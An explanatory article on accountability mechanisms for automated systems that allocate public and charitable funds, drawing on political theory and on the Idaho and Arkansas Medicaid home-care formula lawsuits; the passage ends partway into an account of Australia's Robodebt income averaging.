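# Accountability mechanisms for autonomous systems that allocate charitable or public funds

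## What accountability is, and how it differs from good intentions

An allocation system is any automated process that decides, or largely determines, who receives money or aid and how much. Governments, aid agencies and foundations use such systems. A welfare office may use a formula to calculate a weekly payment from a questionnaire, a relief agency may rank households by a statistical estimate of their poverty, and a foundation may use a language model to read its grant applications. A system's recipients are the people and organisations that receive the funds, apply for them or lose them. Accountability mechanisms are the arrangements that make whoever runs such a system answer for it, through courts, auditors, parliaments, ombudsmen, complaint offices and sometimes the recipients themselves. The ideas behind these mechanisms mostly predate the software and come from public administration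 and political theory.

Suppose a family foundation makes 200 heating grants of £1,000 each winter in a town where 1,000 households apply. The trustees used to read the applications themselves, but now a program scores them and sends the money to the top 200. The trustees gain nothing from it, and a researcher who later visits the applicants finds that 160 of the grants went to people who could not heat their homes. The foundation also posts the scoring code on its website. A woman whose application failed writes to ask why and gets only an automatic thank-you. No trustee has to read her letter, no outside body will take up her complaint, and if the program misread her rent, only she suffers for it.

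### Answering to a forum

The foundation is generous, fairly accurate and open about its code, but it is not accountable in the sense Mark Bovens defined in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). The paper is about the European Union, but its definition applies elsewhere too. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an audit office, a parliament or a superior. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Accountability requires all of these elements. The foundation's website provides only some information. The trustees could take the code down at any time, and a visitor who found a mistake in it could not make them respond.

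Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition should include consequences, since reporting and debate may seem enough. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even if it is never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from sharing information voluntarily. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because some effective forums cannot punish. An ombudsman often cannot fine anyone but still wins redress, and an audit office that exposes waste usually leaves it to parliament to press the minister.

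On this view, transparency helps accountability but cannot replace it. Grant and Keohane (2005) reach the same conclusion about international bodies in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, where they argue that published information achieves little without agreed standards, sanctions, and someone strong enough to apply them consistently. Accountability also differs from accuracy, which is a property of results, and from benevolence, which is a property of motives. A system can be accurate while its operator answers to nobody. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from participation. If the trustees held a town meeting about their criteria, the townspeople would have a say beforehand, but no one would yet have to justify to them what happened afterwards.

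The word "accountability" grew out of bookkeeping. Bovens traces it to 1085, when William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed, and observes that citizens now call the authorities to account instead. In welfare, the authorities still call citizens to account as well. A claimant documents her rent, her income and who sleeps in her house, and can be penalized heavily for a mistake. Much of the dispute about allocation systems is over whether the office that runs the formula owes her anything comparable in return.

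It can also be hard to identify the actor. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. So many people work on a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Software adds more people. A vendor wrote the heating program, a data broker supplied the incomes, an employee set the cut-off, and the trustees approved a summary. Forums can hold the organisation liable as a whole, make its head answer for everyone, or work out each person's share of responsibility. Courts often hold the whole organisation liable, so they do not have to identify the programmer at fault. The program itself is poorly suited to be the actor. It can print a reason, but a fine or dismissal would have no effect on it, so the obligation to answer for its decisions stays with the people who adopted it.

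### Why good results do not settle who may decide

Legitimacy, the right to make a decision for others, is different from making the decision well. Grant and Keohane draw this distinction when they explain that accountability is meant to expose two sorts of abuse: the use of power without authority, and decisions that are unwise or unjust. The heating foundation may make wise and just decisions without being able to show that it has the authority to make them.

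Political theorists have made this point most forcefully about philanthropy, even though its motives and results are often good. In *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), a podcast interview from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, the political theorist describes two harms that can accompany even beneficial giving. Donors can take control of matters, such as schooling, over which citizens should have an equal say. They can also make beneficiaries defer to the donor's idea of what is good for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philanthropy* (2024), the philosopher Rob Reich regards large-scale philanthropy as an exercise of power and a plutocratic element in a democracy.

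Saunders-Hastings and Reich's *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) discusses the idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a voice in it. Its example is the HIV programme that the Gates Foundation launched in Botswana in 2000. By 2005, deaths from AIDS had fallen significantly, but maternal deaths and child mortality had risen, and critics suspected that the programme's higher salaries had drawn doctors out of primary care. The head of a partner fund conceded that there might have been a distorting effect but replied that his was not a fund for local health. Saunders-Hastings and Reich think the good effects of the foundation's work probably far outweigh the bad, but they object that the funders reserved for themselves the right to decide which effects counted.

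Their deeper argument concerns paternalism, which they define as an attempt to influence someone that expresses a low opinion of her ability to choose or act well for herself. Suppose a philanthropist offers a woman a benefit on condition that she later has less scope for choice. The offer takes nothing from her when he makes it, her consent may be genuine, and she may end up better off. It can still be paternalistic if he wants the restriction because he does not trust her judgement. They compare this to wealthy parents who set up a trust that releases money to their grown children in stages, at 18, 30 and 45, for approved purposes only. An allocation program can produce a milder version of this even without placing conditions on the money, because whoever designs the score decides what counts as need and applicants have to accept that decision.

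Grant and Keohane distinguish two models of who should hold the powerful to account. The powerful answer to those who entrusted them with power in the delegation model, and to those whom their actions affect in the participation model. Trustees would therefore answer to donors under the first model and to applicants under the second. Grant and Keohane found that non-governmental organisations seldom have well-defined procedures for answering to anyone beyond their contributors and members. This explains a recurring dispute over automated aid, in which an agency truthfully says that its funders audit it closely and recipients truthfully say that it does not answer to them.

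Rubenstein (2024), in *International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations*, has doubts about the obvious remedy of giving recipients more of a say. She argues that large aid organisations are political actors, not just groups of well-meaning people. Once an organisation governs inclusively, though, its governing starts to look normal, and people stop asking whether it should govern at all. The all-affected principle also implies that people unaffected by a decision should stay out of it, which is a much more radical idea for a foreign charity. Yet staying out may mean failing to help with a problem that the charity or its donors helped cause. Rubenstein leaves this dilemma unresolved, since the powerful can hardly be involved without having influence. Even cash programmes that try to minimise their own influence have some; there is contested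 evidence that neighbours who receive nothing become less satisfied with their lives.

### The case for results

Accountability procedures cost money. If 200 of the 800 households refused by the heating foundation appealed, and each appeal took £100 of staff time, the bill would equal twenty grants. Unless the appeals corrected a comparable number of mistakes, a trustee who cared only about how many houses were heated would do better without them. Procedures also take time, and in a famine or a flood the delay may do more harm than the expense. Bovens acknowledges that too much control can turn agencies into rule-obsessed bureaucracies, and that too much concern with integrity can make them less effective.

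Recipients may see it the same way. Someone who cannot pay for heating has a clearer interest in getting the money soon than in the constitutional position of the body that sends it. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, would add that a donor's duty is to do as much good as possible, and that procedures matter only if they contribute to that. Even Reich, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes him, values foundations because they can experiment over longer horizons than state agencies and commercial firms are likely to. A foundation that had to defend every failure before a forum might stop experimenting.

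Libertarians also appeal to the donor's freedom. They see a gift as a kind of contract in which the giver may attach any terms she likes and the other side may decline. Robert Nozick points out that nobody thinks every hopeful suitor should have a vote on whom a woman marries. Saunders-Hastings and Reich take this example seriously, but reply that the contract view would be more plausible if background institutions were already just and people had had a say in the rules within which private donors act. In the actual world, people mostly have not had that say. A donor who claims to act in the interests of certain people also has a weaker excuse for shutting them out than a company that openly pursues its own interests.

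These objections are good reasons mainly for limiting how much procedure a system carries; a £20 voucher scheme, for example, does not need a tribunal. They are weaker reasons for having no forum at all, because nobody can appeal to good results unless someone has checked them. In the imagined town, that happened only because a researcher happened to visit. Saunders-Hastings and Reich point out that foundations face neither competitors nor elections. A foundation whose program started to choose badly might therefore not find out for years. Bovens treats learning of this kind as one of the main purposes of accountability, alongside democratic control and the prevention of abuse.

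### Public money and charitable money

Much depends on whether the money is public or charitable. Philosophers have traditionally separated justice, which gives particular people claims that the law may enforce, from charity, which lets the giver choose whom to help and how. A statutory benefit is a matter of justice. If the law says that households below a certain income must receive a payment, an eligible household that gets nothing has been denied something the state owed it, and can ask a court to confirm this. The woman who wrote to the heating foundation cannot claim that the trustees owed her £1,000, because they did not owe it to any particular person.

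She may still have a complaint. The foundation invited her to apply under published criteria, so it seems to have owed her an honest application of them, whether or not it owed her money. The line between charitable and public funds is also less clear in practice than in theory. Many countries subsidise donations through the tax system, and governments fund much of the aid that international charities distribute. Where public provision has failed, a charity may be distributing goods that justice already required someone to supply. Will Kymlicka, whose view is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concludes that charity in such conditions is at best a second-best response to injustice and takes its proper aims from justice. So a charity's recipients can often demand reasons and a correct reading of their data, but they usually lack a forum with the power to order payment.

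### Four degrees of automation

A fixed rule is the simplest kind of allocation system. People write down every step in advance, such as how many points to give for low income or for a child under five, and the computer adds up the points. The same answers always give the same total, and anyone who has the rule can check the arithmetic by hand. Things go wrong when the data are false, the rule is bad, or the agency keeps the rule secret.

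People building a statistical model choose what to predict and which past records to use, and a fitting procedure calculates the weights. The model then produces an estimate about one person based on what was true of similar people. Agencies use such models for targeting, which means choosing recipients by their estimated need. A household's estimate can be wrong even when every fact in its file is correct, which makes it hard for the household to know what to appeal against.

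A language model, trained on very large amounts of text, can rate applications from an instruction such as "rate how well this project serves rural schools". Anyone can read the instruction, but it is only part of the rule that determines the rating. The rest was learned in training and can't be read in the same way. A small change in the instruction may change the ratings, and the explanation the model gives may not describe how it produced the score.

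An agent, usually a language model with access to other software, takes actions as well as producing text. Human review, meaning review by a person with the information, time and authority to change the system's output, usually happens between recommendation and payment. If the agent can send money itself, that gap disappears. Grant and Keohane distinguish checks, which require someone else's cooperation before an act takes effect, from accountability, which always comes after the act. A second signature on a payment is a check, and an appeal is a form of accountability. When an agent pays immediately, only the appeal remains, and the money may be gone by then.

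As systems move from fixed rules towards agents, the people in charge hand over more decisions that they never spelled out. Political theory's model for this is the trustee, an official who receives discretion and later defends its use. A human trustee can be questioned about her reasons and can lose her post. Neither remedy works on software, so whoever chose to delegate must do more of the explaining. But the degree of automation is not a measure of danger, since a crude formula that stops payments to a million people can do far more harm than a language model whose ratings three officials read and argue about.

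### Exclusion and inclusion error

An exclusion error occurs when the system refuses or misses an eligible person, and an inclusion error when it pays an ineligible one. In the imagined town 200 of the 1,000 applicants could not heat their homes, and the program's choices came out like this:

| | Paid | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not heat their homes | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Could heat their homes | 40 | 760 | 800 |
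| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The exclusion error is 40 out of 200 eligible households, or 20 per cent. The inclusion error is 40 out of 200 grants, also 20 per cent. Dividing by the 800 ineligible households instead would give 5 per cent, so it is important to know which denominator was used. The foundation could also report that the program was right about 920 of the 1,000 applicants, but a program that refused everybody would be right about 800.

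Averages can also hide differences between groups. Suppose that 50 of the eligible households rent by the week, and that 30 of the 40 wrongly refused are among them. Their exclusion error is 60 per cent, compared with under 7 per cent for the other eligible households. Now suppose that the trustees fund 300 grants, which go to 185 eligible households and 115 others. The exclusion error drops to 7.5 per cent, but the inclusion error rises to 38 per cent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to leave a family cold compared with paying one that could have managed. Somebody must have the right to make that judgement, because accuracy figures cannot settle it.

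### Audit, contestation and consent

In an audit, the operator or someone independent checks a system's rules, data or results against a stated standard. The choice of standard can decide the result. The heating program would pass an audit of its overall accuracy but fail one of its results for weekly renters. Audits can find patterns that no single applicant could see. They can also find inclusion errors, which the people who benefit seldom report. Audits are weaker at securing remedies, because public auditors usually cannot enforce their recommendations and depend on a minister or parliament to act. Bovens calls this arrangement diagonal accountability.

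Contestation covers any route by which a recipient can challenge a decision or the rule behind it. The woman in the example might say that the program misread her rent, or that rent should not count at all. To do either, she has to know that a decision was made and roughly why, and to reach someone with authority to change it while the change would still help. A low number of complaints proves little, because recipients may be unable to complain. Rubenstein notes that aid agencies have set up complaint procedures that went unused because they required literacy in places where few people could read. Her earlier article *Accountability in an Unequal World* (2007) identifies a harder obstacle, that weaker parties cannot sanction stronger ones. As a second best, she proposes surrogate accountability, in which a third party does some of the work of holding the stronger party to account on the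 weaker party's behalf.

Consent means that recipients knowingly agree to a rule, or to a use of their data, and have a real option to refuse. The option to refuse is the difficult part. If people must share their phone records or go without food aid, a signed form is little evidence of consent. Saunders-Hastings and Reich allow that people in this position may truly be choosing the best option open to them, and that the choice deserves respect even though the options were unfair. They would therefore improve the recipients' bargaining position and leave them free to accept. A rule that ranks people raises another difficulty, because those near the bottom have good reason to refuse. Consent to such a rule probably has to be collective, by a vote or a meeting. Because consent comes before the decision, it adds to the rule's legitimacy but does not make anyone answer for the results.

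### Four questions for any allocation system

Accountability depends on who authorised the rule, who can inspect it, who can overturn a result, and who bears the consequences of error. At the heating foundation, the trustees authorised the rule, anyone who reads code can inspect it, nobody can overturn a result, and refused applicants bear the consequences of error. The foundation's annual report would mention only that the code is open to inspection. For a state benefit, a legislature might authorise the rule, auditors might inspect it, a tribunal might overturn results, and the agency might have to pay arrears for its errors. In both cases the answers have to hold in practice, and a right of appeal is of little use to someone who needed the money in January if the tribunal takes two years.

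Recent research on AI governance adds that an instrument helps only those who can invoke it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from Amartya Sen's distinction between formal rules and institutions (*niti*) and what these deliver to people (*nyaya*). It draws on 49 AI governance documents from 19 American states and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. Its four questions about any instrument are who is affected, what harm the authorities track, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the result. An instrument that covers only the first two lets the state see its systems but leaves out what an affected person can do.

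North Carolina's rules on AI show the gap between good intentions and accountability. State agencies must keep inventories of their AI systems, and a state framework directs them to notify people whom a system may affect. But by its own terms the framework creates no enforceable right, so a benefits claimant cannot use it to make an agency tell her about the AI. She can still appeal a benefits decision through a county hearing, a state hearing and then the courts, but if she does not know that AI played a part, she has little reason to raise it there. Federal policy has moved in a similar direction. A 2024 memorandum required notice and a chance to opt out, and its replacement in April 2025 dropped both while keeping inventories, appeal and human oversight.

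Gaikwad and colleagues warn that inventories and published plans may therefore win public trust before anyone has a binding way to challenge a decision, a risk they call "legitimacy before protection." They offer this as a hypothesis and have not shown that it happens. Their close reading covers a single state, they interviewed no residents, and they accept that a duty on an agency can work without a matching private right. The state's timetable offers a test, with a public feedback mechanism due in December 2026 and disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions due in March 2027. They argue that if the plan is working as a sequence, the feedback mechanism should specify which office receives a concern and what that office can do about it, and the disclosure should reach claimants and direct them to an appeal.

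## Home-care hours set by formula in Idaho and Arkansas

Idaho and Arkansas adopted formulas that turned an assessment of a disabled person into a number, which was a yearly budget in Idaho and a weekly allowance of hours in Arkansas. Disabled people who lost some of their care at home learned of the cut by letter but did not know the reason for it. Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for the care. Millions of elderly and disabled people rely on Medicaid for help with bathing, dressing and eating, and each state designs its own rules for who gets that help and how much, as Osman, Paul and Weil explain in *Calculated Need*.

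### From an assessment to a number

Idaho's programme serves adults with developmental disabilities who qualify for a place in an institution but choose to live at home or in the community. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains how the state set budgets for its roughly 3,600 participants. An assessor working for a contractor visited the participant, usually with a guardian or relative present, and ticked boxes on a six-page form. For using the toilet, the options were independent, supervision, assistance and total support. The assessor entered the answers into a computer, and the state's software started with a fixed sum, called the constant, and added or subtracted a dollar amount for each answer. For one plaintiff, K.C., the constant in 2011–12 was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87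 for her living situation, which brought her budget to $30,167.94 before her other answers were counted.

Anyone with the list of amounts could check that sum, but the list didn't show whether $8,881.87 was the right amount for K.C.'s living situation, because the state had derived the amounts from past participants' records with statistical software. Participants had to draw up a plan of services that cost no more than the total, and a state employee then approved or refused it. The plaintiffs' *Class Action Complaint* alleged cuts of as much as 42 per cent without explanation. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group representing the plaintiffs, put the complaint online in 2019.

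Arkansas let nurses set home-care hours for about 17 years. According to a case summary from the legal research service Midpage (2017), they assessed each person and used their own judgement, commonly allowing up to 56 hours a week. On 1 January 2016 the state took that discretion away and began sorting people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), a news article reposted by Templeton Watch, describes an algorithm that fits on about 20 printed pages and uses about 60 descriptions, symptoms and ailments, from fever to reliance on a ventilator.

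Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, had advanced dementia and ate through a feeding tube, had her home care cut from 46 hours a week to 35. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) reports that 47 per cent of participants lost hours. In a later case, the Arkansas Supreme Court recorded the plaintiffs' allegation that their hours had fallen by 43 per cent on average and by as much as 56 per cent. Those figures cover only people who sued, so they probably overstate the typical loss. The plaintiffs said they had gone without food, stayed in soiled clothing and missed treatments.

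### What *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires

The legal basis for complaints about missing reasons is *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 US Supreme Court decision. The Constitution forbids a state to take a person's property without due process of law, and the Court treated welfare benefits as property for people legally entitled to them. Before a state stops the benefits, it must therefore tell the recipient what it intends to do and why, and give her a hearing at which she can answer. The hearing has to come first because someone who lives on the benefit may be unable to wait for one afterwards. The state must give reasons because a recipient who is told only a figure cannot prepare a reply.

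A later decision, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), sets the test for how much procedure is required. Courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error under the existing procedure and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government. These protections apply only to legal entitlements, so applicants to the imagined heating foundation would not have them.

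### *K.W. v. Armstrong*

The Idaho plaintiffs sued in January 2012, the year after the state sent its notices. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the Department of Health and Welfare would not release its formula and called the grounds for the reductions "trade secrets". The court made the department restore the earlier budgets and barred it from cutting them again until it released the documents behind its calculations and wrote a notice explaining the cut.

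The department tried three times to write an adequate notice. The court rejected the first two because they did not say why a budget had fallen. In 2015 the federal appeals court agreed about the first. Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) notes that the Medicaid Act itself requires a notice to contain reasons. The third notice came closer, but it let an assessor tick a box saying she had "observed or verified" a change in the participant's abilities. If she had relied on someone else's remark, the participant would not have known and could not have disputed it.

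Disclosure brought out a problem that no better-worded notice would have cured. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho found that the department had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and had thrown out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. In 643 of the others, the Medicaid number matched nothing in its systems. More were incomplete or absurd, including one that gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The department loaded 998 records into its software, which could use only 733 of them, or 21 per cent of the original number. (The court's statement that 66 per cent went unused roughly fits the 2,212 records left after the first cull, but not the full 3,512.)

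The department argued that its final sample of 733 records was still statistically significant. That sample might have been enough if the lost records had resembled the remaining ones. But the department's own analyst found that the region around Caldwell was substantially under-represented because record-keeping there had changed, so at least some of the losses were not random.

The department estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 per cent of participants too little, which would be 360 to 540 people, but it had never counted the inadequate budgets. It pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, and the court replied that this did not help participants whose budgets were too small. The department knew it should recalibrate the formula every year but had not done so. A manager testified that lawyers had advised it to halt testing during the lawsuit, so suing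 the state may have delayed the repair of the formula.

Appeals mattered a great deal with a formula like that. Idaho used to have a person review the software's figure, and 62 per cent of the budgets went up as a result, but the state abolished this stage. After that, a programme manager could raise a budget only if the participant's "health and safety" required it, a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined, and participants received no reasons for a refusal. The officer who heard appeals over service plans had no authority to change a budget. Participants could look at the booklet in which the assessor had scored their abilities, where a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. However, the department would not let them copy the booklet or use it at a hearing, citing the publisher's copyright and a fear that people would rehearse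 the answers.

Many participants could not have managed an appeal even under better rules. Almost 39 per cent had no legal guardian or conservator, and 859 people had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them. A service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. When a lawyer asked the programme manager how the department made sure that people with nobody to help them could appeal, she answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

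In March 2016 the court ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property. Due process entitled them to a reliable procedure but did not guarantee any particular sum. The court required the department to define "health and safety" in writing, give reasons when it refused a review, and provide access to the scoring booklet at hearings, under a protective order if needed to address the publisher's concerns. Before confirming any cut, the department also had to get a commitment from a competent person to help the participant appeal. Because the parties' experts disagreed about how to fix the formula, the court told the parties to agree on a better one and a schedule for testing it. The court dismissed the plaintiffs' claim that the budget limits were discriminatory on their face, and it refused to declare that every cut put participants at risk of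 being institutionalized.

### Waiting for a replacement

The court approved the parties' settlement in January 2017. The parties aimed to have a new budget formula within two years. Until it was ready, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, each participant would keep the highest budget they had received since July 2011, and the state would train and pay people to help with appeals. The frozen budgets have probably been the most valuable result of the case for recipients.

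The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) recounts how the state chose a new assessment, the Supports Intensity Scale, with advice from a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers. Apparently nobody asked whether participants could see the scale's user's manual. When the lawyers requested it in 2021, the department was willing to share it, but the association that publishes the scale refused. In 2023 the court ruled that participants needed some access. Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) reports that the judge offered a fallback: independent assessors with access to the manual would help people who questioned their scores. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to choose another assessment.

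This is an example of Bovens's problem of many hands. The department was the party in court, but another organisation owned the part of the system that participants needed to see. To avoid this, a state can agree on disclosure terms in the contract before it builds anything on the tool.

The state had also missed a June 2022 court deadline, partly because it had accepted pandemic funds whose conditions would have required it to run the old and new assessments side by side. In March 2025 the court held the department in contempt. The judge called the question close and acknowledged serious efforts to comply, but found that the department should have asked for more time instead of delaying on its own authority. He ordered it to pay a year of the opposing lawyers' monitoring fees. He denied the plaintiffs' request for stronger interim protections, and remarked that federal courts "aren't at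 their best" when supervising reforms of this kind. By then a special master, an expert the court appoints to oversee a case, was helping the parties choose another tool.

The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (January 2026) described the department as "back to square one". It suggested that lawmakers take back money granted in 2022 for services under the abandoned model, which care providers had been receiving as higher rates. Together with other changes, this would bring the total cut in providers' rates since September 2025 to 10 per cent. Lawmakers cut rates for disability providers that session, according to News From The States. Nine years after the settlement, participants had the right to inspect the old formula, but the department still had not developed a new one.

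### Ledgerwood and the missing notice in Arkansas

Arkansas recipients first sued in federal court. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (Justia), Ethel Jacobs won her claim about inadequate notice but lost her claim that the new method lacked ascertainable standards. The method used tiers with fixed hours, which are a kind of standard, even if few people can understand them. The court had earlier dismissed another plaintiff, Ledgerwood, for lack of standing. He had cerebral palsy and needed help with every daily activity.

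He and others then sued in state court in January 2017, arguing this time that the department had adopted the algorithm without the public notice and comment that Arkansas requires for new rules. The department had published a notice about combining two care programmes but had not mentioned that an algorithm would replace the nurses. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*, a letter had told participants that they would keep receiving "the same services". The trial judge blocked the cuts while the case continued, and the state's Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)* notes that the plaintiffs did not have to finish the department's own appeals first. In May 2018 the trial judge issued a final ruling that the department had broken the law on rulemaking.

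That took 16 months, compared with more than four years in Idaho, and the plaintiffs did not have to prove anything about the quality of the algorithm. But the department was still free to adopt the same method through the proper procedure, and it quickly issued an emergency rule that used it. The judge held the department in contempt, but the Supreme Court found the emergency rule valid, as Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) reports. The department then adopted another rule by the ordinary procedure, and the judge lifted his injunction.

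Arkansas could not go back to having nurses set the hours either. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* quotes an email in which a federal Medicaid official told the state that her agency would not approve a "subjective methodology such as professional discretion". Her objection was reasonable, since two nurses can give the same person different hours and neither may be able to explain exactly why. Replacing the nurses with a formula made decisions more uniform, but it also removed the only person in the room who could notice an absurd result.

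The AI Incident Database records that the algorithm reportedly contained errors and that small changes in the answers could alter the hours wildly. Neither fault decided the state case. A public comment period is unlikely to uncover a coding error, because commenters see the agency's description of the rule, not the program that carries it out. Finding such an error requires access to the code or a set of test cases with known results.

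In the same news article, carried by University of Michigan IHPI, the Idaho plaintiffs' lawyer Richard Eppink argues that a system too complex to explain to the people it affects is not doing its job. Brant Fries, a designer of the assessment system used in Arkansas, finds that argument "really strange". He recommends protecting people already in a programme from sudden cuts. That safeguard would have protected Jacobs whether or not she understood the algorithm, but it would not help new applicants, who have no earlier allocation to keep.

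### How many errors appeals can find

Both lawsuits depended on people who complained. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who studied disability insurance, argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. For example, if a formula gives 500 people too little care and 60 of them appeal and win, the appeals office has corrected every error brought to it, but the other 440 people still get too little care. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, summarise Mashaw's alternative, the "management side of due process", in which an agency continuously monitors whether its decisions are accurate, fair and prompt.

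Idaho's 62 per cent figure shows the difficulty of relying on individual challenges, because it covers only the budgets that someone reviewed and cannot give the error rate among the rest. Mashaw's remedy also has a weakness, since it works only if the agency wants to find its errors. Idaho's department understood that it should test its formula every year but did not, and this came out only because of a lawsuit. The same doubt about individual challenges applies to South Africa's appeals against its automated grant test and to Australia's automated welfare debts, known as Robodebt.

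Sometimes the error is in how the whole system works rather than in any single decision. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, people in Missouri who applied for food assistance had to complete an interview within 30 days, usually by phoning a call centre. Some plaintiffs rang ten or twenty times without getting through. Callers abandoned 32 per cent of the calls that reached the interview queue, and about half of all denials were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview. Each denial for a missed interview looks correct on file, but the judge ruled that the system violated due process. Daw and colleagues call the problem "emergent arbitrariness" because it comes from congestion rather than a written rule.

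They built a queueing model, a mathematical description of how callers arrive, wait and leave, and fitted it to data from the court documents. The formula in federal guidance, Erlang-A, assumes that people who hang up never call back. Applicants for food assistance usually do call back, because they have nowhere else to go. In a simplified version, if 32% of callers hang up on each attempt and all of them redial, 100 applicants make about 147 calls (100 ÷ 0.68). Longer queues make more people hang up and redial, which lengthens the queues further. An agency that ignores these repeat calls in its planning will hire too few staff.

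The agency had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff and was already struggling to keep the ones it had. Using the model, Daw and colleagues also calculate that it could achieve the same improvement with fewer new staff if it shortened calls or made people renew their benefits less often. The result depends on the model's assumptions about how callers behave, and it does not establish how long a wait the Constitution allows. But a court could ask an agency for such figures before denials accumulate, which is not possible through an individual appeal.

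### Evidence, and reasons that fit the law

The Idaho case suggests that the success of a challenge depends largely on whether the challenger can see the evidence. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, looked for this pattern in 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. Government benefits were only one of the seven fields covered, which also included employment, housing and criminal justice. He recorded whether the challengers had obtained full, partial or no access to evidence about the system, and counted a challenge as successful if they won a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

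| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open | Success among resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

The gap is large enough to matter, but the comparison is too poorly controlled to show cause. Strong cases attract better lawyers, who are better at extracting evidence, and Stewart says this selection almost certainly explains part of the association. The 9 per cent figure is based on 11 resolved cases, while 17 others without access were still open. Stewart also coded every case himself. When he recoded 50 of them two weeks later, his judgement on access matched in 47, but that does not show that another reader would agree. The six cases that failed despite full access all involved online platforms, which American law shields from liability for much of what their users post, so evidence does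 not help when the law recognises no claim.

Idaho closely fits Stewart's list of the ways a challenge can fail. A person may get no reason, a reason without evidence, evidence but no forum, a forum without standards, or a victory without a remedy. Idaho's participants met most of these, starting with an unexplained notice and ending with a replacement that did not come. Stewart proposes a right to rerun a system with altered inputs and see whether the result changes. K.C. could have used it to learn how a different answer about toileting would change her result, without seeing the code. A rerun would not have revealed that the state had built the formula from a fifth of its records, because finding that out required disclosure of the data.

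A clear reason can also have no basis in the law. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a way to check for this in CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. A language model translated the eligibility regulations into formal rules. Scripts processed 50 published appeal decisions to extract the county's explanation, its decision and the facts the applicant had presented. A solver, a program that tests whether logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together, then compared the explanation with the rules. For example, if a notice gave excess income as the reason for refusal but listed an income below the legal limit, the solver would report a contradiction and identify the provision involved.

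The system found breaches of legal requirements in explanations that looked reasonable or complete to human readers. An agency could run such a check on every notice before sending it, which would cover people who never appeal. The 50 cases cannot be used to estimate CalFresh's error rate, because they all come from decisions that people had already disputed. A contradiction shows only that the stated reason is invalid, and the applicant may still be ineligible for another reason. The language model may also misread the regulations, so someone who knows them has to check its translation. If a notice correctly applies the right rule to a wrong rent figure, the solver will pass it unless the file includes the applicant's own account.

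## Australia's automated welfare debts

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia used an automated process, which became known as Robodebt, to demand back welfare payments that people had already received, sometimes years before. The formulas in Idaho and Arkansas, by contrast, cut care that people expected to receive. Officials at the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefit offices, designed Robodebt to recover payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. Its rule was simple enough to check with a calculator, and it was inaccurate and unlawful.

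### Income averaging

Australian law bases many benefits on what a person earned each fortnight, but the department started from the tax office's annual figures. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. The software divided a person's annual wages by 26 and compared the result with the income she had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited her to show that the average was wrong. If she did not, the department billed her for the benefit she would have lost at the higher income.

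In a hypothetical example with invented rates, a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. She truthfully reports no earnings while on the benefit, so she owes nothing. But averaging spreads her $26,000 in wages across the year, assigning $1,000 to every fortnight. At that income she would lose half of $900, so the system calculates an overpayment of $450 for each fortnight on the benefit, or $5,850 in all.

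Suppose a man earns $2,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when he is on benefits, hides it, and earns nothing in the other 13. He was entitled to no benefit and owes $6,500. But his annual wages and the reports he filed match the woman's, so the system bills him the same $5,850. A mismatch between annual wages and fortnightly reports is a fair reason to ask questions, but it cannot establish a debt because the annual figure does not show when the person earned the money.

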